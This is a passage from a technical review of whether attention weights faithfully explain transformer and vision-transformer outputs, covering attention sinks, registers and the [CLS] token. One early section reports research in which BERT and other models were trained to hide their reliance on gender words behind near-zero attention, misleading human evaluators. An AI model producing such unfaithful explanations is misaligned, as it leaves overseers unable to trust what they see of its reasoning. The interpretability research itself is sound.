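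$I$ is the set of words to hide, so the penalty grows with their attention share. One of the models was BERT, with the penalty on attention from [CLS]. Pruthi and colleagues blocked attention between the hidden words and the rest of the text, and stopped all other tokens from reading [CLS], so that the information couldn't leak into the permitted words. These are the results when the penalty applied to the average over heads:

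| Task | Words to hide | Accuracy without those words | Ordinary training: accuracy, share | With penalty: accuracy, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | Gender words | 95.0% | 97.2%, 13.9% | 97.2%, below 0.001% |
| Gender of a person | Pronouns | 72.8% | 100%, 80.8% | 99.9%, below 0.001% |
| Film review plus an unrelated sentence | The review | 50.4% | 90.8%, 59.0% | 90.6%, below 0.001% |

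In the third task, a model that can't see the review can only guess. BERT got 90.6% right even though the review's share of [CLS] attention was practically zero. A tiny share of attention therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores a token.

Pruthi and colleagues traced how the simpler models managed this. The LSTM passed the information to neighbouring words before attention was applied, so it still identified gender correctly over 99% of the time when the remaining attention to the pronouns was set to zero. A model without an LSTM dropped to about 50% under the same treatment. During training, it had made the pronouns' vectors much longer to compensate for their small attention weights. Transformers can use both methods, and the skip connection also lets [CLS] read a token in an early layer and carry the information to the last layer, even if that token gets almost no attention there.

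This is the most convincing of the four studies because it shows an attention map that misrepresents a known dependence. However, its models were trained to produce misleading maps, and it gives no evidence that ordinary training produces such extreme cases. It also concerns tokens that have a large effect despite receiving little attention, whereas the usual worry with registers is that they receive a lot of attention but have little effect.

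### Plausible and faithful

Pruthi and colleagues also showed their attention maps to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction of physician or surgeon. With ordinary attention, the students thought so in 66% of cases. With manipulated attention, they never thought so, although the model was just as accurate and still used gender. Yet they rated the manipulated maps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Three people is a very small sample, but their answers agreed almost perfectly.

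The manipulated maps were plausible but not faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will act on it.

Much of the original disagreement came from confusing faithfulness with plausibility. Jain and Wallace were testing faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether attention is explanation depends on which of the two one wants, and that plausible explanations survive the criticism. They also wrote that the existence of adversarial attention distributions should give pause to anyone looking for a single faithful account. The two papers therefore disagree less about faithfulness than their titles suggest.

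Some researchers now explicitly aim for plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a network to turn BERT-style attention patterns into the words that human annotators marked as important. Its objections to faithfulness tests are partly fair, because deleting words creates unnatural inputs and a model may compensate for the missing words. But we can't use a method trained to reproduce human judgements to find where the model departs from them. *ICE* (2026), a test of explanations for language models, measured the correlation between faithfulness and agreement with human annotations in three models. Every correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value, so neither measure was useful for predicting the other.

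Functional routing is a claim about faithfulness. Plausibility can't serve even as a rough check for registers, because no annotator can say how much attention a register should get, whereas a reader has some idea of whether the word "waste" should matter in a film review. The idea that registers are communication hubs has to be tested on the model, because any appeal it has comes from a theory about the model.

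### From one attention layer to many

Bibal and colleagues found that few of the studies in the dispute examined models with several attention heads, and that most relied on one or two tasks. Their survey also describes work by Vashishth and colleagues suggesting that whether attention explains a model's output depends on the task. Altering the attention weights seriously hurt performance in translation, in tasks with pairs of texts and in models built on self-attention, but not when an LSTM classified a single text. Pruthi and colleagues' translation results are consistent with this. Reducing attention to the matching source words from 20.6% to 1.1% lowered translation quality from 24.4 to 20.6 on the BLEU scale, although a model without attention scored only 14.9.

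The finding that attention weights hardly matter doesn't transfer to transformers as a general rule, but the reasons behind it still apply, some more strongly. For example, an LSTM mixes words once before attention, while a transformer mixes its tokens again in every layer.

When removing attention weights leaves the output unchanged, the result is also weaker evidence in a transformer. In the LSTM models, the word states could reach the classifier only through the attention layer. If someone sets the weight from [CLS] to the registers to zero in one layer of DINOv3, information from the registers may already have reached [CLS] in earlier layers, or may reach it later through the patches. An unchanged output would therefore show only that this connection was dispensable. Shuffling the weights in a single layer has the same weakness, since the skip connection carries most of each token's state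 past the shuffled attention.

The comparison with leave-one-out importance doesn't carry over directly to registers either. Deleting a word from a text leaves a different text, which the model might have been trained on. A register isn't part of the image, so deleting it changes the model but not the input. A large effect could therefore show only that the model depends on the register being present.

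### Tests since 2025

Few people now defend raw attention weights as faithful explanations without further evidence, though *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, notes that they remain a common debugging tool. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* defends a processed version, "efficient attention", arguing that it gives minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for the output. Most recent work tests whether attention explains the output by intervening on a particular model, and the results vary by case.

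*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compared attention with the effect of an intervention in detectors of fake speech. The correlation was 0.62 (p = 0.03) in one of the two standard test conditions and −0.28 (p = 0.35) in the other, with the same attention mechanism. The p-values imply only about a dozen data points in each condition, so the second result is better read as no detectable relation than as a negative one. In that second condition, one group of cues consistently received high attention, yet removing its branch of the network made the detector more accurate. High attention there indicated that the branch affected the output, but not that it helped.

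*ICE* found similar variation in language models. Its faithfulness score for attention was 86.4% for Llama 3.2 on pairs of sentences but 44.0% for GPT-2 on film reviews. Scores below 50% count as misleading. Gradients were no more reliable, and accounted for most of the 18 misleading results among 56 English configurations that used deletion. This is a problem for the 2019 tests that used gradients as the standard for judging attention.

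*CVTA* (2026), which presents a model for predicting irregular time series, is more favourable to attention and concludes that the model's weights are faithful. Following Serrano and Smith, it removes either the three most attended variables or the three least attended and rescales the rest. Removing the least attended variables barely changed the error. The conclusion is too strong, because Serrano and Smith's attention rankings also beat a random order and failed only when compared with a better ranking.

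*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a simple model to predict, from a language model's attention weights, how removing parts of the input would affect its output. The predictions are about as accurate as those of a method that uses much more computation because it performs new removals for every example. Attention weights evidently contain information about these effects, but the simple model had to be trained on actual removals to extract it. The method also ignores interactions between tokens.

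The most direct comparison in large transformers is by Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*. They score each source by how much it adds in the direction of the attention output $o_i$, using the projected value vectors $f(x_j)$ from before:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, a_{ij} f(x_j)\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos\big(o_i, f(x_j)\big)$$

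The scores sum to one over all sources and heads, and a source whose vector points against the output gets a negative score. In the earlier example where the registers' vector of norm 3.0 pointed against the patches, the registers would score 4.5 and the patches −3.5. These scores describe the cancellation correctly, but they no longer look like shares.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems and educational web text. They ranked the tokens by each of four measures, set the value vectors of the top or bottom fraction to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the text. Raw attention was the worst measure. Multiplying it by the length of the value vector helped, and the full contribution score did best for every model, dataset and removal rate.

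Cunningham and Muça Cirone's main comparison leaves out attention sinks, the tokens that draw a disproportionate share of attention. They excluded any token whose direction nearly matched that of the token marking the start of the text, because deleting such tokens would have distorted a comparison meant to measure the importance of meaning. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it means that their ranking of the four measures applies to ordinary words. In that comparison, they never deleted the tokens most like registers, which draw large shares of attention and have no words of their own.

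## Why would a head attend to a token that adds almost nothing?

BERT's separator token, [SEP], draws more attention than almost any other token. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured this in *What Does BERT Look At?*, using BERT-base and 1,000 Wikipedia extracts, most of them 128 tokens long. Each extract had two paragraphs, each followed by a [SEP]. In layers 6 to 10, the two separators received over half of all attention, while an even split across 128 tokens would have given them about 1/64.

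There is good evidence against the idea that heads attend to [SEP] for information it has collected about its paragraph, which would be functional routing. To collect that information, [SEP] would have to attend broadly to the paragraph's words, but it gave more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP]. It could still have collected some in the first few layers, before it began to draw so much attention.

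Clark and colleagues suspected that when a head's function doesn't apply, it attends to [SEP] as a "no-op", the programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. In one layer 8 head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, with 86.8% accuracy. Words that aren't nouns have no such verb, and in this head they mostly attend to [SEP].

They tested the idea by computing the gradient of BERT's loss on masked words with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradient for [SEP] becomes very small. The formula for the attention output explains what this measures:

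$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

The gradient is small if the value vector $v_j$ is short, or if it points in a direction that hardly affects the loss, so the result agrees with the short value vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues later found for [SEP]. But the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in one weight while all the others stay fixed. Softmax doesn't allow that, because any attention that [SEP] loses has to go to other tokens. The test therefore shows that [SEP] adds little, but not that BERT could do without it.

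### Softmax and the need to do nothing

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it can't switch off when it has nothing useful to add. Spreading its attention evenly would add the average of all the value vectors, which is rarely zero. A head can instead learn to attend to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found this pattern in both text and images. In one BERT head, almost all the attention went to [SEP] and punctuation marks, which had short value vectors. For some inputs, part of the attention went to other words, so the head updated only some of the tokens. In a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, the attention went to uninformative patches, such as those in the background. Their value vectors were clearly shorter than those of other patches, though not as close to zero as in BERT.

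Switching a head off in this way requires extreme scores, because a softmax weight can never be exactly zero. Suppose a head attends over 201 tokens, as in DINOv3, and gives one of them 99% of its attention, with the rest split evenly among the other 200. The exponential of that token's score must be 19,800 times as large as that of each other token, so its score must be about 9.9 higher. Bondarenko and colleagues argue that training keeps widening this gap, and that the model produces extreme activations to achieve it.

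They checked this by training BERT with a modified softmax that stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts them off at zero and one, which makes exact zeros easy to reach. With the best setting, the largest activation fell from about 735 to 20. BERT also predicted masked words slightly better, with perplexity (lower is better) falling from 4.49 to 4.41. This is fairly strong evidence that the extreme activations came from heads learning to add nothing.

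*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a version of this argument for a task in which the model must do nothing until a particular trigger appears. A one-layer softmax model can bring its error close to zero only by giving nearly all attention to a fixed token, the sink, at every position without a trigger. For a model with several layers, the proof guarantees this only at some position in at least one layer. ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, can solve the task without a sink. The title is somewhat too strong, since the sink is necessary only for this kind of task. The proof also doesn't establish how many heads in a real model face such a task.

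The idea that sinks exist to absorb unwanted attention has become so common that some definitions include it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, requires a sink to contribute little despite receiving a great deal of attention. This definition excludes any heavily attended token that contributes a lot.

### Null sinks and broadcast sinks

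Fesser and colleagues define a sink only by the attention it receives and treat what it contributes as a separate question. A token s is a sink in a given head if every query token gives it at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention, for small $\varepsilon$. They call it a null sink if its value vector is close to zero, so that it adds almost nothing to the tokens that attend to it, and a broadcast sink if its value vector has ordinary length, so that every query token receives roughly the same substantial update.

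They also prove how short a null sink's value vector has to be:

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

Here $\delta$ is the length of the longest update that still counts as doing nothing, $\varepsilon$ is the most attention that the attending token may give to all tokens other than the sink, and $V$ is the length of the longest value vector among those other tokens. Together, the other tokens add a vector of length at most $\varepsilon V$. The sink's contribution is the whole update minus that vector, so if the update is no longer than $\delta$, the sink's contribution is no longer than $\delta + \varepsilon V$. The sink gets at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention, so its contribution is also at least $(1-\varepsilon)\lVert v_s \rVert$ long. Therefore $\lVert v_s \rVert \le (\delta + \varepsilon V)/(1-\varepsilon)$.

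If a head gives one token at least 95% of its attention (ε = 0.05), its output has length at most δ = 0.01, and the other tokens' value vectors have length at most V = 1, then that token's value vector can be no longer than (δ + εV)/(1 − ε) = 0.06/0.95, or about 0.063. This is about 6% of the maximum length allowed for the others.

The bound is useful only when the sink takes nearly all the attention. For a token that gets 30% of the attention, ε is 0.70 and the limit rises to 0.71/0.30, or about 2.4. Its value vector could be more than twice as long as any other and the head could still add almost nothing, if the vectors cancelled out. The 29.1% of attention that Parodi and colleagues report for DINOv3's registers is an average over heads, so the bound can't be applied to it. To apply the bound, one would have to look for individual heads in which a register takes almost all the attention.

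A broadcast sink has a different signature. Suppose its value vector is (2, 1) and three readers give it weights of 1.0, 0.95 and 0.90. Ignoring the small contributions from other tokens, they receive (2, 1), (1.9, 0.95) and (1.8, 0.9). These are all multiples of one vector, so the matrix with the three updates as its rows has rank one. In general, if $a_s$ is the column of weights that the readers give to the sink,

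$$O = a_s v_s^\top + E$$

where no row of the remainder $E$ is longer than $\varepsilon V$. Because of this remainder, the rank of a real update is almost never exactly one. Fesser and colleagues therefore use the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 have a stable rank of 102/100, or 1.02.

If all patches give the sink the same weight, its update moves them all by the same vector and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The update can affect those differences only later, when the MLP or another layer responds to the shift differently for different patches.

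### Two toy tasks

Fesser and colleagues trained small models on two artificial tasks, one for each kind of sink. Both tasks used sequences of 32 random vectors as tokens.

In the task for null sinks, a model with a single attention head and no MLP had to update some tokens and leave others alone, depending on which side of a fixed direction each token's vector lay. Every trained model solved the task with a null sink rather than by spreading attention so that ordinary value vectors cancelled. The sink formed fastest when about half the tokens needed no update, but it also formed when only 10% or as many as 90% did. It even formed when the task required a weaker update instead of none.

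Fesser and colleagues tested a model with a dedicated token that was the same in every input. Tokens that had to keep their state gave it 99.3% of their attention, while tokens that needed an update gave it 1.2%. The dedicated token's projected value vector had a norm of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens, so the head was clearly using it to turn off updates for tokens that had to keep their state.

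The second task required a real broadcast. In each sequence, the source was the token with the largest component along a fixed direction. The model had to find this token, rotate its vector in a fixed way and add the result to every token. The trained model had two layers with one head each, and the source received 92.9% of the attention in the first layer and 96.7% in the second. The sink's position therefore changed with the source from sequence to sequence.

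Fesser and colleagues then changed the sink in several ways and recorded the model's mean squared error on the original task:

| Change to the sink | Null task | Broadcast task, layer 1 | Broadcast task, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Set its value vector to zero | 0.019 | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Use the sink's value vector from another input | 0.019 | 0.102 | 1.949 |
| Use an ordinary token's value vector from another input | 0.500 | 0.255 | 2.013 |
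| Remove attention to the sink | 0.144 | 0.589 | 2.269 |

In the null task, zeroing the sink's value vector makes no difference because it was already almost zero. Replacing it with an ordinary value vector does a lot of damage, which shows that the large attention weights can transmit an update. Removing attention to the sink also does damage, because softmax then gives the weight to ordinary tokens and the model adds their value vectors where it should add nothing. Swapping between inputs is uninformative here because the sink token was identical in every input by design.

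In the broadcast task, Fesser and colleagues swapped the sink's value vector in layer 2 for another sequence's, which raised the error against the original target to 1.949. The error against the correct output for the other sequence's source fell from 1.914 to 0.230, so the tokens had received the other sequence's message. An ordinary token's value vector changed the output by about the same amount but didn't bring it closer to that target.

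Zeroing the sink does even more damage in layer 1 than in layer 2, but swapping the layer-1 sink's value vector hardly matters. Nearly all of the message travels through layer 2, though someone who had only zeroed the sinks would probably have concluded that layer 1 carries more of it. The layer-1 sink shows strong presence dependence and weak content dependence, even though the model's task can't be solved without passing on content.

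These experiments show that training can produce both kinds of sink and that the interventions can distinguish them. Because each task was built to require one kind, the experiments can't show which kind real models have.

### Sinks in trained vision models

Fesser and colleagues found both signatures in DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 model. Some sinks had value norms below a fifth of the usual size, consistent with null sinks. Those with ordinary norms had updates with a stable rank of about one, as expected of broadcast sinks.

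The location of the sink also changes with depth. It is usually [CLS] in the early layers but shifts to patches in deeper layers. The shift is clear in EVA Giant, a large vision transformer from another family, and weaker in OpenAI's large CLIP model, which was trained on captioned images. A map of attention to [CLS] or the patches therefore depends heavily on which layer it comes from, even if the heads do the same thing in every layer.

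In DINOv2-G with four registers, the registers take over nearly all of this attention from [CLS] and the patches. They serve as both kinds of sink, but most register sinks have short value vectors, so registers usually add very little in the heads where they dominate attention most completely. This fits poorly with functional routing and with Darcet and colleagues' view that these tokens store and pass on global information. Each head computes its own value vectors, so the same register could be a null sink in one head and a broadcast sink in another, which would make "null register" and "broadcast register" misleading names.

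*Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, a blog post reporting experiments on several models, gives another reason to doubt that patches become sinks because of what they contain. In the DINOv2 model it examines, the sinks are the same four patches in the top left corner of every image. Swapping the learned position vectors of the corner and central patches moved the sink to the centre. Attention to the corner patches fell from 80.3 to 1.7 times the average, and attention to the central patches rose from 1.0 to 79.8 times. This fits poorly with Darcet and colleagues' finding that outlier tokens tend to appear where a patch resembles its neighbours. However, the post studies a smaller model than theirs and hasn't been peer reviewed.

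The post also traces the sinks to the direction of the keys. Swapping the key directions of sinks and other tokens moved 99% of the attention, whereas swapping only the keys' lengths changed it by less than 2%. The model computes keys and values with separate matrices, so a token can become a sink because of its key's direction, while its value vector may be almost anything, including close to zero.

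### What the sinks in these models transmit

Fesser and colleagues made the same changes to sinks in pretrained vision transformers as in the toy tasks, and also replaced each sink's value vector with its average for that attention head.

Null sinks behaved as they had in the toy task. The final patch states changed little when the sink's value vector was replaced with zero, an average or one from another image. They changed much more when the replacement came from an ordinary token, or when the patches could no longer attend to the sink. The null sink evidently keeps attention away from tokens whose value vectors would do harm. If an experiment blocks attention to a token, a large effect may therefore look like evidence that information was passing through that token, when the damage comes from the extra attention weight on the other tokens.

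*Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* describes what seems to be the same kind of sink in CLIP. In the last layer, [CLS] attends to a few patches 56.5 times as much as to ordinary ones. Zeroing two, four or eight of these patches left CLIP's image classification accuracy between 54.00% and 54.69%, compared with 54.19% before. The test shows only that this classification task doesn't depend on whatever the patches contain, which is weaker than the post's conclusion that they contain no semantic information.

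Zeroing the value vectors of broadcast sinks, or removing attention to them, substantially changed the final patch states, so later layers do use what these sinks supply. But replacing a sink's value vector with the head's average, or with the sink's value vector from another image, had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value vector, so most of what these sinks supply is the same for every image.

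"Broadcast" is therefore a slightly unfortunate word. It correctly describes one token sending the same vector to many others, but it suggests news about the image, as in the toy task, where a swapped value vector carried the other sequence's message. In the pretrained models, the sink works more like a bias term, a constant vector that a layer adds to its output. If $c$ is that constant vector, the update to patch i is roughly

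$$o_i \approx a_{is}\, c$$

The vector $c$ hardly depends on the image, but the weight $a_{is}$ can. Patches whose queries better match the sink's key receive more of $c$. The update can therefore carry some information about the image, but only one number per patch and head. That number comes mainly from the patch's own query and the other tokens' keys, so almost none of the information has to come from anything the sink has collected.

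The patches show that the model depends on such a sink being present but only a little on its content, so the sink is not a communication hub in the sense that matters for functional routing.

This conclusion is limited because Fesser and colleagues tested selected heads and measured changes in the patch states, not performance on a task. A small change could still matter for some uses of the features. They also studied heads in which one token dominates. A head that gives a register 30% of its attention may not count as having a sink, and it could carry image-specific information that these tests would miss.

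### Training with another way to do nothing

If null sinks exist because softmax gives heads no other way to add almost nothing, they should disappear when heads are given another way. Fesser and colleagues tested this with gated attention, which Bondarenko and colleagues had already proposed as a way to prevent extreme activations. In Fesser and colleagues' version, the model multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the state of the token that is attending. The head can then suppress its update regardless of which tokens it attends to.

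Fesser and colleagues also tried to give broadcast sinks a substitute. Their "global pathway" combines all tokens into one vector and adds it to each token, outside the attention heads. In the toy broadcast task, the model did not use this pathway at first, and the most heavily attended token in the second layer still received 91% of the attention. That figure fell to 6% once they added a penalty on the part of the attention update that all tokens share, while the error hardly changed (0.144 compared with 0.140).

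They then trained four large vision transformers, all without registers, on unlabeled ImageNet images using a method called LeJEPA. The table below shows the average number of sinks per image and the linear probe scores, with segmentation measured on ADE20k and Pascal VOC 2012.

| Model | Null sinks | Broadcast sinks | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 21.2 | 60.1 |
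| Gating | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 21.6 | 59.5 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 18.1 | 52.7 |
| All three | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 21.7 | 61.0 |

Gating removed the null sinks, as predicted, but broadcast sinks became about 40 times as common. Just over half of the gated model's sinks were on [CLS]. Fesser and colleagues interpret this as shared computation moving into broadcast sinks once the heads no longer need null ones.

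Part of the increase may have a simpler explanation. Sinks were classified by the length of the value vector, but the gate acts after the value vectors have been combined. A head in the gated model can therefore attend to a token with an ordinary value vector and then suppress the result. This would be counted as a broadcast sink even though the head added almost nothing. Measuring the update after the gate would show how many of the 3.80 are real broadcasts.

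The evidence for the fall in null sinks is also weaker than it looks. The ordinary model had only 0.25 null sinks per image across 368 heads (23 layers with 16 heads each). That count also depends on a relaxed rule, under which a token is a sink if at least 90% of readers give it at least half of their attention. Under the original definition, which requires every reader to do so, the ordinary model has at most 0.02 null sinks per image, so gating has almost none to remove. The rise in broadcast sinks holds under this stricter rule, from 0.02 to 1.56. It also holds when the threshold for every reader is raised from half to 90% of its attention, with the count going from 0.00 to 1.05.

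Each row of the table comes from a single training run, stopped after 50 epochs of a schedule meant for 100. The two models with the global pathway also started with a different scaling of their layers' updates. Small differences between the probe scores are therefore not worth interpreting. But all three scores in the third row are well below the ordinary model's, even though the third-row model has the fewest sinks, so having fewer sinks doesn't guarantee better features.

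A separate set of runs tested registers and used three random starts for each design. All the models trained for the full 100 epochs.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 69.4% | 16.6 | 43.8 |
| Four registers | 69.3% | 18.7 | 49.9 |
| Gating | 69.5% | 18.6 | 48.0 |
| Gating and registers | 69.4% | 20.0 | 52.2 |

Neither change affected classification, but each improved segmentation, and combining them improved it most. The segmentation scores can't be compared with those in the previous table because the probes were trained differently. Fesser and colleagues trained the VOC probe for 25 epochs here, which they had found in the earlier runs was too few for it to finish learning. Part of the gain on VOC may therefore only mean that the probe learned faster.

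Gating lets heads switch off without giving the model extra tokens in which to store or pass on information. It still raised the ADE20k score by almost as much as registers did. Much of the benefit of registers could therefore come from giving heads a harmless place to send their attention, rather than from communication through the registers.

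## Does the classification token use the patches it attends to?

The most familiar attention maps from vision transformers are those of [CLS] in the last layer. Many people think they show what the model looks at, largely because of the first DINO model. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) reports that DINO's maps traced the outlines of objects, even though the model was trained without labels. Different heads attended to different objects, including small or partly hidden ones.

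Caron and colleagues kept the patches that made up 60% of a head's attention and compared them with the true outlines of the objects. They scored the match by Jaccard similarity, which is the overlap between two regions divided by the total area they cover. On Pascal VOC 2012, the best head scored 45.9 out of 100 in a small DINO model and 27.3 in the same architecture trained with labels. A random baseline scored 22.0.

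The model trained with labels classified ImageNet photographs more accurately than DINO did (79.8% compared with 77.0%), even though its maps were only a little better than the random baseline. A model can evidently recognise objects well without a [CLS] map that outlines them. The outlines aren't specific to [CLS] either. *Teaching Matters* (2022), a comparison of vision transformers trained in different ways, averaged the attention of the patch tokens instead and got masks of comparable quality. The maps are good evidence that these models separate objects from their surroundings, but they don't establish that [CLS] builds its summary from the highlighted patches.

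### The assumption behind the maps

Reading the map as an explanation requires what Lappe and Giese call the patch integration assumption: the model's global output is a weighted average of patch features, and the attention from [CLS] supplies the weights. In a model with registers, the attention output for [CLS] has a second part:

$$o_{\text{[CLS]}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

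This formula leaves out [CLS]'s attention to itself and the skip connection. A map over the patches shows only the weights in the first sum. If the second sum is much larger, the map may rank the patches correctly and still be misleading about where the output comes from.

In *Register and [CLS] tokens induce a decoupling of local and global features* (NeurIPS 2025), Lappe and Giese tested the assumption in all four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. They first measured last-layer attention on photographs from MS COCO, averaging over heads. In the small and base models, [CLS] attends mainly to patches, while in the large and giant models it attends more to registers. In the giant model, the share of attention going to patches varies widely between photographs, from almost none to most of it.

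Since attention alone can't show what each group contributes, Lappe and Giese also computed the last layer's output from one group at a time, setting the other group's attention weights to zero. They compared each partial output with the full one using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\;\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

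Each row of $X$ is the full output for one image, and the same row of $Y$ is the partial output for that image, both with the average over images subtracted. $XX^\top$ is a table of dot products between the full outputs for every pair of images, so it shows which images have similar outputs. $YY^\top$ is the same table for the partial outputs, and CKA is the cosine between the two tables. It is 1 if both outputs arrange the images in the same way and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

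When each output is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation. Suppose the full outputs for three images are −1, 0 and 1. Partial outputs of −3, 0 and 3 give a CKA of 1, and so do 1, 0 and −1, because CKA ignores overall scale, reflections and rotations. Partial outputs of 1, −2 and 1 give a CKA of 0.

In the small and base models, the patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly. The match got much worse with model size, and in the giant model the register-only output was closer to the full one. The same pattern held for ImageNet photographs.

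Lappe and Giese then trained a classifier on the full outputs, using one example of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and gave it outputs computed from only one group of tokens. It performed poorly on patch-only outputs from the large and giant models. In one extreme example, the giant model's patch-only and full outputs for a photograph had a cosine similarity of −0.0092, so the two vectors were practically at right angles. Lappe and Giese note that not every image produces such a large mismatch.

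This is strong evidence that the assumption holds in the last layer of the smaller models and fails in the larger ones. It also means that a clean-looking map can still be misleading, because registers removed the bright specks from the giant model's maps without making the patches the source of its output.

### Can constant registers produce the same result?

The three comparisons respond differently when the registers add the same vector to every image's output. Suppose the patches supply (1, 0) for half of the images and (−1, 0) for the other half, while the registers always supply (0, 10). The cosine between the patch-only and full outputs is only 0.10, although every difference between images comes from the patches. CKA correctly gives 1 because it first subtracts the average across images.

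The −0.0092 example is therefore weak evidence by itself. The classifier test has a similar problem. The classifier was trained on full outputs, so removing a constant vector could move the patch-only outputs to the wrong side of its boundaries. Lappe and Giese conclude that the larger models don't extract class-relevant information from the patches in this layer. The test doesn't establish this, because a classifier trained on patch-only outputs might have done much better.

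The CKA results are more convincing, but registers can appear to dominate in these too, even when their value vector is the same for every image and only the attention they get changes. Suppose that vector is always (0, 20), and the registers get 40% of the attention for some images and 60% for others. They then contribute (0, 8) or (0, 12) to the output. If both amounts are equally common for each of the two patch vectors, the patch-only output has a CKA of 0.24 with the full output, and the register-only output has a CKA of 0.97.

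This could matter in practice because attention to registers varies so much between images in the giant model. The low patch-only score would still count against the patch integration assumption, but the high register-only score wouldn't prove that registers carry information about the image. Fixing the registers to their average state would test more directly whether they do.

Lappe and Giese address one argument that registers are constant across images. In the giant model's next-to-last layer, the state of the highest-norm register has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. Wang and colleagues had found similarly high values for the outlier patches in models without registers, and concluded that these tokens don't depend on the image. But Darcet and colleagues had used probes to decode information about the image from them.

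Both findings can be true, because a few very large entries can dominate a cosine. The vectors (100, 3) and (100, −3) have a cosine of 0.998. If the learned scale in layer normalisation shrinks the first entry of each vector to 1, the cosine becomes −0.8. Layer normalisation does shrink this register's extreme entries, so the cosine of 0.9989 doesn't prove that registers are constant. The shrinking doesn't prove that they vary in a way the model uses, either.

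### What arrives through the skip connection

A last-layer attention map can also mislead in models without registers. Lappe and Giese studied the original DINOv2 models, which have none, and compared the length of the vector that the patches add to [CLS] in the last layer with the length of the vector that the skip connection carries forward. Both lengths were substantial in the three smaller models, but in the giant model the skip connection supplied most of the output.

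In the giant model, the state of [CLS] one layer before the last is also very similar to its final state. In the smaller models, it changes sharply in the last layer. Lappe and Giese attribute this change to the patches, although the last layer's MLP could cause some of it. Using CKA again, they found that the patch-only output matched the full output poorly in the larger models.

The giant model's [CLS] token still contains information about the image, but most of it was added before the last layer. The usual attention map from the last layer then shows where a late correction comes from, and maps from earlier layers might be more relevant.

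The skip connection also affects how important the register result is, because Lappe and Giese left it out when they compared registers with patches. If the giant model with registers relies on the skip connection as heavily as the one without, the registers dominate only a small addition to [CLS] in the last layer. They could still have contributed in earlier layers, which this experiment didn't test.

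Lappe and Giese suspect that the largest models have more capacity than their training task needs, so these models form most of the global summary before the last layer. This fits earlier work showing that some very large classifiers separate their classes before the final layer. The explanation remains a hypothesis because Lappe and Giese didn't vary capacity independently of the other differences between the models.

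### Building models whose maps can be trusted

Lappe and Giese recommend building models without registers and without a [CLS] token in the hidden layers, so that the global output must come from the final patch tokens. Patches could still turn into stores of global information, as happened in the original DINOv2. To prevent this, they favour training penalties that act directly on the patches, such as one that Wang and colleagues used to keep each patch similar to its neighbours.

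They acknowledge that nobody had compared such a model with an equally complex one that has registers, so the loss in accuracy was unknown. They also couldn't explain why the giant model relies on patches for some images and registers for others.

Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, provide part of the missing comparison. They trained large models with the DINOv2 method, including two that use the CaiT design. In CaiT, the patches pass through the main network without [CLS], which is added at the end and attends to them in two extra layers.

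Some of their models also have an "attention bias", which gives each head learned additions to its keys and values. It prevents high-norm patches, as registers do, but it consists only of fixed parameters, so it can't store anything about a particular image. The detection column in the table shows average precision on COCO, and higher is better in every column.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k | VOC | COCO detection |
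|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DINOv2 | 85.3% | 45.7 | 82.1 | 45.6 |
| [CLS] added at the end | 84.0% | 43.5 | 80.8 | 43.1 |
| Four registers | 85.3% | 45.6 | 82.2 | 46.4 |
| Attention bias | 85.4% | 46.2 | 82.2 | 46.0 |
| Attention bias, [CLS] added at the end | 85.2% | 45.3 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| Attention bias, separate layers for [CLS] and patches | 85.2% | 48.4 | 84.0 | 48.2 |

Adding [CLS] at the end lowers every score in the ordinary model, but reduces scores very little with the attention bias. This is encouraging for Lappe and Giese's proposal, although Marouani and colleagues didn't test whether the resulting maps were more faithful.

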